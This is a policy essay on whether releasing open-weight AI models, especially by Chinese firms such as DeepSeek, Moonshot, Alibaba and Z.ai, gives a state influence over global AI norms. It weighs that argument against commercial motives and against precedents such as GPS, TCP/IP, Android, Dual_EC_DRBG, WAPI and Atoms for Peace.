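# Open-weight AI models as a tool of state influence over global AI norms

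## Open weights and the argument that releasing them gives a state influence

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download, run and modify such a model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so others can use the model only through a service. In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American closed models of the time, and Chinese companies have led open-weight development since.

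The national AI plans of China and the United States both call for open models. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) describes such models as a growing part of how each country uses soft power. The underlying argument is that a government gains a say in how other countries build, test and regulate AI when its companies give their models away. Supporters of this argument often leave some of its steps unstated.

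The Chinese developers that recur throughout are DeepSeek, Alibaba (the e-commerce and cloud group that makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) profiles these four and counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. In the United States, Meta has published its Llama models and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, although OpenAI's main models are closed, as are Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Mistral, in France, also publishes weights. Most users download the weights from Hugging Face, an American hosting platform. The public bodies that also recur include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

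### What a download gives its owner, and what the publisher loses

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published in November 2026, consists of 2.8 trillion numbers and uses about 104 billion of them in any one computation, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte per number, the file is roughly 2.8 terabytes. Nobody can look up the model's views or rules in the file, because its knowledge, refusals and phrasing are spread across the numbers. The usual way to find out what they are is to run the model.

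Someone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, without an internet connection and without sending data to the developer. Smaller open-weight models fit on a laptop or even a phone, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, puts the cost of hardware for running the most capable ones at full capacity in the millions of dollars. Many users of large models therefore rent computing power from a cloud company, which may have no connection to the model's developer.

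The holder can also change the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, adjusts the weights and produces a derivative model. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission on China, uses that term for any modification of a base model. Harvey, an American company that makes AI for lawyers, spent about two months training Kimi K3 in some 1,750 simulated legal work environments and named the result Tenet. In Harvey's tests, Tenet fully completed nearly twice as many general legal tasks as the original. Wu's *中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (2026), an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes this case and Composer 2, a programming model that the American company behind the code editor Cursor built on Kimi K2.5. The article also describes Inkling, a model from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab. Inkling did not start from Chinese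 weights, but it largely followed DeepSeek's architecture, and Kimi K2.5 was among the models used to write some of its training examples. It is not a derivative model in this sense, so a count of derivatives would leave it out.

Finally, the holder can pass the file on, changed or unchanged, within the terms of the licence. Some licences impose almost no conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, for example, required businesses with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model.

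These freedoms come with a loss of control for the publisher. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, lists controls that a developer has over a closed model but not over a published one: deciding who gets access, watching for abuse, withdrawing a release and sending a repair to every user at once. A developer can still publish a repaired version, but users have to choose to install it, and the developer cannot recall the original. Hugging Face can take a file down, which stops casual users, but determined ones can still find copies that others have stored or reposted, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

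The developer also loses most of the direct revenue, because any cloud company can offer the same model for less. It keeps its staff, its training data, its own paid service and the next version. Any influence it has over people who already have the weights must come from one of these, or from hardware and cloud services sold by other companies from its country.

### Open source and hosted access

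News reports often call open-weight models "open source", but strictly speaking that term requires more than releasing the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI that requires four freedoms for everyone: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To meet this definition, a developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most publicly released models don't meet it because their developers publish the weights but withhold the data and training code.

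Releasing only a model's weights limits outsiders in two ways that matter for influence. They can measure how the model behaves but cannot check what data its developer used to train that behavior. They can also modify the model, but they don't have the method for training the next version from scratch.

Hosted access is the use of a model on someone else's servers, through an app or a programming interface (API). The same model can be available both hosted and as open weights, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced it on 23 October 2026 for use in the company's apps and through its API, with the weights to follow by 4 November. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried it that day through the API, at $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent in and $10 per million sent back. For almost two weeks, Kimi K3.1 Pro was in practice a closed model,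 because every request went to servers Moonshot chose, and the company could have raised the price, changed the answers or cut off a customer. Once the weights were released, anyone with enough hardware could run the model without Moonshot, while others kept paying for the hosted version.

A government can cut off foreign users of a hosted model by simply ordering the company to stop serving them. The White House did this in 2026 when it suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, a decision it later reversed. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and former chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, considers that episode a reason other countries turned to open weights, according to Gardels in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*.

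### Influence, norms, standards and soft power

A state has influence over a foreign government when that government decides something differently because of what the state has done or could do. A model's popularity abroad does not amount to influence if ministries there would have written the same rules anyway.

Soft power is influence through attraction instead of force or payment. The American political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term around 1990. A norm is a shared expectation about how people should build, test or use AI, whether or not anyone has written it into a rule. A standard is a specification that makers follow so that their products work together or buyers and inspectors can judge them by the same measure.

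The word "norm" covers things that work very differently, and arguments about open weights tend to switch between them. One kind of norm is a technical standard, such as OpenAI's format for sending requests to a model, which became a standard through use. Willison accessed Kimi K3.1 Pro with a general tool for services that follow this format, and the model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives instructions for running it behind the same kind of interface. The leading Chinese open-weight model thus follows an American company's convention. Developers follow the convention because their software would otherwise stop working together, and no government had to agree to it.

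A behavioural default is the answer, refusal or assumption a model produces when neither the user nor the company deploying it has given an instruction on the point. Ng gives the example of asking what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, where the answer depends on whose model one uses. A default starts as a property of one model file and becomes a norm only if enough people come to regard the answer or refusal as ordinary. Nobody formally agrees to it, and a deployer who notices it can try to change it, though many will never notice.

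A treaty rule, such as a duty to test powerful models before release, binds the states that ratify it. They negotiate it openly, can complain when another party breaks it, and must make a public decision to leave. A government may therefore use Qwen heavily in its ministries and still vote against China on testing rules, or sign a treaty that China drafted while hardly using Chinese models. Evidence of influence over standards or defaults does not by itself show influence over treaties.

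### The argument in four premises

Ng gives one of the clearest versions of this argument. He holds that many nations are adopting Chinese open-weight models, that the models' answers carry a nation's values abroad (he calls this "a tremendous source of soft power influence"), and that companies everywhere increasingly build their products on a Chinese supply chain. He leaves mostly implicit the role of the Chinese state and the step from what companies use to what their governments accept. The full argument needs four premises.

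1. A government causes, steers or can stop the releases. The three verbs differ a great deal in strength. Borràs (2025), in *Open models and practical propagation*, writes of China as having opted for open models, in part for international influence, which is close to "causes". Webster makes the weaker claim that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights and has not done so. A state-backed release, one that a government funds, directs, encourages or licenses, can sit anywhere along this range, so the degree always needs stating. Companies that chose and paid for their releases unprompted would refute the strong reading. The weak one would fall only if companies went on publishing after their government had told them to stop.

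2. Foreign users adopt the models widely. Adoption here means steady use in real work, which downloads measure badly, since one person may fetch a file ten times and never use it while a company may fetch it once and serve millions. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source has the full picture. The premise is false if the downloads come mostly from the publisher's own country or from people trying things out, while foreign businesses and public offices do their daily work on other models.

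3. Adoption creates dependence on that state, or carries its models' defaults into other countries. Dependence is a situation in which losing a supplier would cost the user more than it can readily bear. It turns on the switching cost, meaning the money, time and lost quality involved in replacing one model with another. If users could move to a rival within days and hardly feel it, there is no dependence. Defaults are a separate route and fail separately: if fine-tuning or a line of instruction reliably removes them, or if models from different countries give much the same answers to begin with. To refute the premise one has to close both routes.

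4. Dependence or defaults change which rules, tests and agreements foreign governments accept. The natural test compares countries that rely heavily on one state's models with otherwise similar countries that do not. If the two groups sign the same agreements and write the same testing rules, the premise is false. Timing matters too, because a government that sided with China for a decade before its companies downloaded anything cannot count as a convert.

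The argument depends on all four premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If a reader gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent.

Releasing open weights could also give a state influence without adoption or dependence, if other governments think better of a state whose companies share their models. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a Xinhua report, presents the releases in this spirit, as advanced and affordable tools for less developed nations. That would be soft power in Nye's sense, and it might work on a minister whose country barely uses the models. The argument still needs a version of the fourth premise, in which goodwill rather than dependence leads the minister to accept some rule he would otherwise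 have rejected.

### The commercial explanation

The rival account is that companies publish weights because it is good for business, and that any political effect is a by-product. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) collect both business and political motives, often quoting the people who made the decisions.

In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were still closed, its founder Yang Zhilin said that a company with a leading model would very likely be irrational to publish it, and that laggards published theirs to stir up the market. By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2, a choice Yang described as part conviction and part market tactics. He said publishing did not improve the base model but could bring in customers who built on it, such as a startup that trains a specialised legal agent on top of K2. Harvey's Tenet closely matched that example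 a year later.

Alibaba rents out computing power, and its chairman, Joe Tsai, expects free models to raise demand for it. Open release also appeals to companies that trail the American leaders because a free model that is good enough for most jobs limits what OpenAI or Anthropic can charge. Meinhardt and colleagues describe open release as a way for researchers to gain credibility abroad, and they see the success of permissively licensed models as pressure on everyone else to follow. Baidu, whose chief executive had been a prominent defender of closed models, published its Ernie 4.5 weights in June 2025.

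Analysts disagree about how much a shortage of chips explains why Chinese companies release open models. Webster thinks limited access to chips makes it hard for startups to serve users while training their next model, so letting others serve the users is attractive. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that this is not the main driver, because Alibaba has the most computing power in China and releases the most, and Meta published its models without facing any export controls. Their examples show that open release doesn't require scarcity, but scarcity may still have mattered to a small company like Moonshot.

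If the commercial explanation is right, companies in similar market positions should publish weights whatever their nationality, and they should stop when publishing no longer helps their business, even if their government wants them to continue. If a company released weights at a loss because officials wanted it to, that would be evidence against the commercial explanation.

The two accounts are partly compatible. The commercial one contradicts the claim that a government causes the releases, but it allows for a government that could stop them and prefers not to. Kotasthane and colleagues likewise allow that Beijing may be amplifying a trend it did not start. A state may also back open weights for reasons other than foreign influence. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, interpret Chinese support for them largely as a response to a shortage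 of computing power at home.

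## How earlier open technologies and standards gave governments influence abroad

A government that backs open weights gains influence only if foreigners come to depend on something it controls or adopt something it wants to spread. Six older technologies show how often that has happened. Five are American, and the only Chinese case is a failure. Most are American because the US government paid for so much early work on computing, navigation and nuclear power.

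### GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a group of American military satellites that broadcast time signals. A receiver calculates its position from how long the signals from several satellites take to arrive. It only receives signals, so anyone can use the system without registering or paying.

In the April 1973 memo that launched GPS, the Pentagon told the designers to consider civilian needs, and The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS* traces civilian use to that memo. Popular histories give a later date, September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace. Two weeks later, the White House offered GPS to civilian aircraft from 1988, when it expected the system to be ready (Speakes, 1983, *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on the Soviet Attack*).

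The US armed forces kept a more precise, encrypted GPS signal for themselves and selected allies. They also deliberately added an error to the public signal, which was called Selective Availability. According to *BeiDou* (Millner, Maksim and Huhmann, 2022), this worsened civilian readings by 50 metres horizontally and 100 metres vertically. President Clinton ended the practice in 2000, six years ahead of his own deadline. His goals included worldwide acceptance of GPS and private investment in American GPS technology, according to his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000). He added that the United States could now deny the signals region by region, so it could end the global error without giving up control. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, according to its information page *Selective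 Availability*.

Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, attributes the early date partly to Washington's fear that the deliberate error was encouraging other countries to build their own systems. The European Commission had already proposed a European system in *Galileo* (1999), at a cost of between €2.2 billion and €2.9 billion. It objected to relying for safety on satellites outside European control, and worried that a monopolist might one day start charging. The Commission had explored joint development with the United States, which was unwilling to share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons. The free GPS signal also made competition harder, because Galileo would need public money for as long as GPS stayed free.

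Fear that Washington might shut off GPS was enough to make Europe build a rival system, Galileo, although Lewis puts the chance that this would ever have happened at zero. American officials spent several years arguing that Galileo was unnecessary, and accepted in 2003 that they could not stop it. In the agreement that followed, Europe kept its signals clear of the frequencies that the US military planned to use, and the United States adopted the European signal design for its own future civilian service. Building a rival gave Europe a say in a world standard that it had not gained as a GPS user.

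China had a more direct reason to build its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou. In Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, a retired Chinese military official recalls that the army lost track of two of the three missiles it fired near Taiwan in 1996, and blames the loss of GPS. His account does not prove that Washington cut the signal on purpose. *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs* (Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski, 2014) mentions early objections to BeiDou within China, but the country went ahead and completed the system in June 2020.

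Phone chips now read several satellite systems at once, so, as Millner and colleagues point out, the world adopted BeiDou without abandoning GPS. These chips also removed most of the leverage a provider could gain from its signal, because a country that loses one still has three others. Ground stations on a partner's territory could tie users more closely to BeiDou. They improve its accuracy and also let the Chinese government monitor where users are. Pakistan agreed in 2013 to host five of them.

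### The Internet protocols

TCP/IP is the set of rules computers use to address and exchange data on the Internet. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn designed it with money from ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. They borrowed ideas from the French engineer Louis Pouzin, whose network lost its government funding in the 1970s.

TCP/IP spread although nearly every government preferred an alternative, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). According to IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, committees of the International Organization for Standardization began drafting it in the late 1970s, and governments in Europe, Asia and North America, including the US, backed it. A 1989 US federal standard required agencies to specify OSI whenever they bought network equipment, and *GOSIP overview* dates enforcement to August 1990. The rule covered only purchases, and many network administrators resisted it and kept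 running TCP/IP, according to a history quoted by Purvy (2022) in *GOSIP & compliance*. NIST, the US standards agency, dropped the requirement and allowed the Internet standards in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995).

Price and timing explain much of the result. In the early 1980s the Defense Department paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. Companies could therefore install working software for free, while manufacturers that wanted to follow OSI had to buy each paper copy of the specifications from ISO. The OSI committees were also slow, partly because anyone with an interest had a right to join.

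In *Untold Internet*, Landweber (2015) argues that foreign governments' resistance to what they saw as an American technology wasted billions of dollars and left most of the commercial benefits to US industry. Landweber helped build the Internet and was on the winning side, but his argument fits the chronology, since American firms had years more practice with the protocols than their European competitors. The US government did not plan this advantage, as its own purchasing policy favored rival protocols.

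The United States did keep a role in the domain name system, which translates names such as those ending in .fr or .com into numerical addresses. A single file, the root zone, sits at the top of that system. In *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005), the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, said Washington would keep its role in authorising changes to the file. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, this arguably gave the United States more influence over the system than other governments had. Other governments complained for years, most loudly at the United Nations summit on the information society in 2005. The United States announced in 2014 that it would hand the role over, and its contract ended on 1 October 2016, according to Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016).

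The U.S. government also did not control later versions of the protocols. Engineers settle those in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which anyone may join. When some of the group's leaders recommended in 1992 that it consider parts of OSI, the members revolted and replaced those leaders.

China adopted TCP/IP and built the world's most elaborate Internet censorship system on top of it. It could adopt the protocols without adopting American views on free speech, because TCP/IP specifies how to deliver packets and leaves each country free to block them.

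### Android and Huawei

Google publishes the source code for the core of Android, its phone operating system, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it for free. It keeps its own apps closed, including the Play Store, where most users get all their other apps. The European Commission, in *Antitrust* (2018), found that Google used the closed part to control the open one. Manufacturers told the Commission that they could not do without the Play Store. To get it, they had to promise not to sell any device running a modified version of Android that Google had not approved. Several large manufacturers therefore turned down Fire OS, Amazon's version of Android. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Google Android* (2026), upheld the finding and a fine of about €4.1 billion.

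The US government had no part in designing this arrangement, but used it in May 2019, when the Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist and Google stopped supplying it. According to Ada Derana's *Google and Android system cut ties with Huawei after US blacklist* (2019), an agency report, Huawei kept access to the published code, but its new phones lost the Play Store, Gmail and YouTube. One of Huawei's chairmen had said two months earlier that nobody had the legal right to take the code away. Losing the apps hardly mattered in China, because the government already banned most of Google's apps and local companies supplied substitutes. One industry analyst thought phone makers needed the apps to stay competitive in Europe, Huawei's second-largest market. Huawei's foreign phone sales fell steeply over the next two years, although American restrictions on its chips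 from 2020 also contributed.

One decision in Washington had very different effects in two markets where people used the same open code, because buyers in only one of them needed the closed part.

Huawei then built a replacement, and in October 2024 it launched a version of HarmonyOS with no Android code. Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026) reports the company's count of more than 100 million devices for November 2026 and a catalogue of more than 460,000 apps and services. The device count is small beside the 2.5 billion active Android devices that Google reported in 2019, but a second American cut-off would hurt Huawei much less.

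Google also decides what goes into the next Android. Android Authority's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026) reports that the company has cut its code releases from four a year to two, while keeping monthly security fixes. According to the technology site Winaero, all development now happens inside Google, and outsiders see new code only when it is finished. Anyone may still copy Android and develop their own version, but they would have to do all the work that Google now does for them.

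### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption needs random numbers that no outsider can guess. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating them. One of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service.

The method uses two fixed public points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working back from the result to the number is infeasible. In each round the generator holds a secret number *t*. It calculates *t*Q and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate, then calculates *t*P and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret. If whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q, that person can recover *t*Q from an output by trying the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits. Multiplying *t*Q by *d* gives *t*P, because *d*(*t*Q) = *t*(*d*Q).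 That reveals the next secret, which is enough to calculate every later output.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, showed this in 2007. They did not claim that the NSA knew *d*, and nobody has publicly proved it since. NIST still kept the method in its standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Within days, NIST advised against using the method. Reuters later reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA in a deal that made the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. NIST removed the method from its draft revision in April 2014.

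If Dual_EC_DRBG was a tool of influence, others could also exploit it. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and outside researchers worked out that intruders had replaced the algorithm's point Q with one of their own. The loss of trust also spread to unrelated American proposals. Delegates to ISO from several allied countries resisted two new NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, and some cited Dual_EC_DRBG as the reason. The NSA, which had once placed its designs in world standards almost routinely, failed to persuade them, and ISO dropped both ciphers in 2018.

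### WAPI

In 2003 China issued its own security standard for wireless networks, WAPI, and required it in wireless equipment sold there. WAPI was incompatible with the security in ordinary Wi-Fi. The government disclosed the cipher only to a group of Chinese companies, so a foreign manufacturer had to work with one of them, probably a competitor, to sell wireless equipment in China. Lewis cites WAPI as an example of a standard used for commercial advantage.

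Intel announced that it would stop selling its Wi-Fi chips in China when the rule took effect, and three US cabinet members wrote to Beijing in protest. China suspended the requirement in April 2004. It then submitted WAPI to ISO as an international standard, but in 2006 national delegations voted for the American-led alternative. WAPI survived in China, where regulators later wanted phones with Wi-Fi to support it as well.

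WAPI, China's wireless security standard, had a large market and a determined government behind it, but foreign companies had no reason to want it. WAPI's cipher did better after China published it in 2006. It became part of an ISO encryption standard in 2021 under the name SM4. By then, anyone could examine it and use it without a Chinese partner.

### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 that the nuclear powers share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Congress changed the law to allow it, and the United States signed cooperation agreements with dozens of countries, under which it supplied research reactors, training and enriched uranium. In return, the recipients promised to use them only for peaceful purposes and to admit inspectors, who came at first from the United States and later from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded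 in 1957.

This is the only one of the six cases in which a government openly traded technology for acceptance of a rule. Inspection was a new and intrusive idea in the 1950s. By 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty required its non-nuclear members to accept inspection and promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. It is hard to say how much the supply of reactors contributed, because many countries joined mainly to keep their neighbours from having the bomb.

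The United States had leverage because recipients still depended on it, especially for fuel. Until the 1970s it was almost the only seller of enriched uranium outside the communist countries, and a power reactor needs new fuel every year or two. When South Korea ordered a French plant that could extract plutonium, the United States threatened to withhold nuclear cooperation and financing, and South Korea cancelled the order in 1976. The American troops stationed in South Korea added to the pressure.

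India shows the limits of the influence that came from supplying nuclear technology. Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied the heavy water to run it, in return for a promise of peaceful use but without inspections. India used plutonium from that reactor for its 1974 nuclear test, and nobody could take the reactor back. The United States later stopped supplying fuel to a different Indian plant, at Tarapur, because India would not open all its facilities to inspection. France took over the supply in 1982, and India still did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had also set up their own enrichment company, Urenco, and France was leading another, which ended the American near-monopoly on enrichment by the 1980s.

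### The cases compared, with published weights alongside

| Case | Could the state withdraw supply? | Did it control a needed complement? | Who governed later versions? | How costly was it to leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Yes, region by region | No, many companies made receivers | US government | Billions to build a rival; almost nothing for phone users once rivals existed |
| TCP/IP | No | Partly: the root zone, until 2016 | An open body of engineers | Very high, since everyone else uses it |
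| Android | Not the published code, but Google's apps and services | Yes, through Google and US trade law | Google | Low in China, high elsewhere |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | No | Possibly a secret number | NIST, with NSA advice | Low once users knew where it was |
| WAPI | Yes, by refusing the cipher | Yes, entry to the Chinese market | Chinese authorities | Low: most foreign users never adopted it |
| Atoms for Peace | Fuel and parts, but not knowledge or delivered reactors | Yes, enriched uranium, until the 1970s | Supplier governments and companies | High until other suppliers appeared |
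| Published weights | Not a downloaded copy, but hosted access | Chips and cloud services, often from another country | The publisher, though anyone can make derivatives | Often low; higher after heavy fine-tuning |

No other technology in the table matches open-weight models. GPS is a live service, so it is more like hosted access to a model, which a government can order a company to end. A downloaded model keeps working, much as a reactor does after delivery, but unlike a reactor it doesn't need new fuel. It does need chips, and for a Chinese model these may well come from Nvidia, an American company. In that case, the United States controls the supply of chips even though a Chinese company published the weights.

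Open-weight models do not have TCP/IP's strong network effects. A computer that uses a different protocol from its neighbours cannot communicate with them, whereas a ministry loses little if another ministry uses a different model. Anyone could also write their own TCP/IP software from the public documents, but having a model's weights is not enough to know how to train its successor. The publisher of a model therefore keeps more power than the Internet's designers ever had.

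Android is the closest precedent for open-weight models, because in both cases a company gives away one version and alone decides whether and when to publish the next. But open-weight models have no equivalent of the Play Store, a closed product that users demand and only Google can supply. The resemblance would be much stronger if a Chinese developer tied its best tools, or its saved records of a customer's work, to its own hosted service.

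Mathematicians could find the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG by reading its specification. Model weights can't be read this way, so suspicions about a model may be harder to confirm or dispel. However, NIST's approval brought Dual_EC_DRBG into products whose owners had never heard of it, and no comparable authority puts a given model into everyone's software. WAPI was secret and compulsory, nearly the reverse of an open release, and is useful here mainly as a caution against assuming that a big home market is enough to spread a standard. Under Atoms for Peace, inspectors could count fuel rods and the supplier could set conditions before delivery. A licence can set conditions on weights too, but the publisher has no inspectors, and a copy looks the same wherever it is.

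### What the cases predict for open weights

A free technology that works can spread even where governments oppose it. TCP/IP spread against the stated policy of most of the world's governments, including that of the United States, which had funded it. Wide use of Chinese models abroad would therefore be unsurprising, and would not by itself show that foreign governments had moved closer to China.

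The publisher of an open technology probably keeps leverage through whatever it has not given away. Huawei could still use Android's code after it lost Google's services, and the loss hurt only where customers wanted those services. For open-weight models, the equivalents are hosted access and the next version. A government that can stop its companies from publishing models can threaten users who need regular upgrades, but it has little influence over a hospital that is satisfied with the model it downloaded last year.

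When a government can use a technology as leverage, others have a reason to stop depending on it, even if the government never uses that leverage. Galileo, the EU's alternative to GPS, took 17 years from the Commission's proposal to its first services in 2016, and Huawei needed a little over five years to replace Android's code. Users of open-weight models should be able to switch faster, because competing models already exist and many programs can work with more than one. That would change if one country's models stayed noticeably better than every alternative for a long time.

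The cases give the least support to the argument's last step, that countries which use a state's technology will come to accept its rules. China adopted TCP/IP and Android without adopting American views on speech. The clearest exchange of technology for a rule was Atoms for Peace, where the supplier wrote inspection into the contract and recipients continued to need fuel. A state that lets anyone download weights without signing an agreement has no similar opportunity to bargain. It could still earn goodwill or establish technical habits that other developers find convenient. But these precedents suggest that to get others to accept a binding rule, it would have to offer something it can still withhold.

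Six well-known cases cannot settle how open technologies and standards gave governments influence abroad, because historians remember the technologies that spread widely or failed publicly. If a ministry adopted a foreign standard and gradually came to share its makers' assumptions, that influence would leave few documents.

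## How far China's government stands behind Chinese open-weight releases

Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their models under their own names. If these releases bring the Chinese state influence abroad, it matters what the government does to produce them, shape them or hold them back. It can stand behind a release in five ways:

- It tolerates a release if it could stop it and doesn't.
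- It encourages releases if it praises them, rewards them with status or makes them easier, but leaves the decision to the company.
- It funds them if it pays for the work, invests in the developer or supplies computing power.
- It directs them if officials tell a company to publish, or decide what it publishes and when.
- It licenses them if a company needs permission before it publishes.

A government can do several of these five things at once, and doing one doesn't imply doing another. An official may license a release he would rather not see, and a state investor may not care whether the company publishes anything. Some also leave more public evidence than others. Plans and speeches are public, and so are many lists of shareholders, but an official can order a release in a phone call. The absence of a known order is therefore weaker evidence than the absence of known subsidies would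 be.

### Official support for open source

Open source has been part of Chinese AI policy since the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, the plan aimed to have universities, companies and the government pool their strengths. Its drafters were not thinking of today's models. Google researchers had published the design behind large language models only a few days earlier, as Webster points out.

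The State Council, China's cabinet, gave open source a larger place in its "AI+" plan of August 2025, which mainly aims to get every industry to use AI. The council promised to support open-source communities, called for open-source projects with international influence, and encouraged universities to count open-source contributions when they judge academic work. That incentive has some force because Chinese universities operate under state direction. The plan also mentions "helping Global South countries strengthen their AI capabilities", in Cheung and Wang's translation. But it is addressed to ministries and local governments and doesn't oblige any company to publish a model.

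Since at least October 2023, when the government announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, Chinese diplomats have presented open models as the fair alternative to American export controls and closed models. They have also offered to share models with African governments as a form of joint development.

Xi Jinping personally endorsed open source on 17 July 2026, telling the World AI Conference in Shanghai, "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Some observers read this as a decision to keep releasing weights whatever the risk. Webster disagrees, because Xi immediately went on to call for more awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable, and closed by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. In Webster's reading, the leadership wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them. The export rules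 the Commerce Ministry proposed three months later fit this reading well, since they would make open release easy but also give officials a legal way to stop it.

China's government is very concerned with control, yet it lets companies publish model weights it can't recall. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents with powerful models, because anyone who wants to reach a large Chinese audience online has to pass identity checks and surveillance. He thinks the danger of cyberattacks on Chinese targets could change their minds, though it evidently had not by August 2026. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that few people have the hardware to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the one country that certainly does, the United States, already has better models.

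Governments also want weights for their own use. With a foreign closed model, data leaves the country, nobody in China can inspect the system and the supplier can cut off access. Users of a Chinese closed model can also be cut off. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can avoid these problems by holding the weights and running the model offline on classified data. Gu Lingyun, a Beijing academic, described open weights in May 2026 as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. These advantages explain why the state would want its own agencies to have weights, but they are a weaker explanation for releasing them to the world, because a company could give a ministry a copy privately.

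### Money and computing power

Some developers have received more state money than others. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which funded it. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a high-level meeting only after the company's V3 model had attracted attention. Moonshot's investors include Alibaba and Tencent. Of the four, Z.ai has the closest ties to the state. It came out of Tsinghua University, a public institution, and has both state and commercial investors.

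Researchers cited by Meinhardt and colleagues found that the government supported open-weight development mostly by creating good conditions for it and seldom by subsidising developers directly. Some local governments go further by offering money and other help specifically to organisations that work with open-source communities. The state also paid for much of the research and education that trained China's AI engineers and helped build computing centres that developers could use. Apart from the local schemes, this support does not depend on whether a company publishes its weights, so most of it supports Chinese AI in general.

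Chinese public bodies are also customers for open-weight models. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems, according to one report. Local technical partners did much of the installation and fine-tuning. This demand rewards developers whose models others can install, and it may encourage open releases more than grants would. But the same incentive would exist in any country whose public offices wanted to run models on their own machines.

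### The companies' reasons

Z.ai, like Moonshot and Alibaba, has business reasons for publishing its models. It kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but according to Li Zixuan, who directs product strategy there, the success of DeepSeek's R1 showed its leaders that a company could become famous by publishing a model and then earn money from its API and partnerships. Li also gave a reason that applies only to Chinese companies: Z.ai had to be open to enter the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API".

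Open weights let American customers who distrust Chinese servers run a Chinese model on American ones. A company that released its weights for this reason did so partly because its link with the Chinese state put off customers. That motive would make it less likely that Beijing arranged the releases, although Beijing may still like the result.

Scarce computing power is another reason Chinese developers publish their weights. Outsiders with their own chips can then do much of the work of running the models and some of the work of improving them. Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of the computing power of the United States, and that this put it about two years behind. Cheung and Wang report that the four biggest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese rivals spent under $40 billion.

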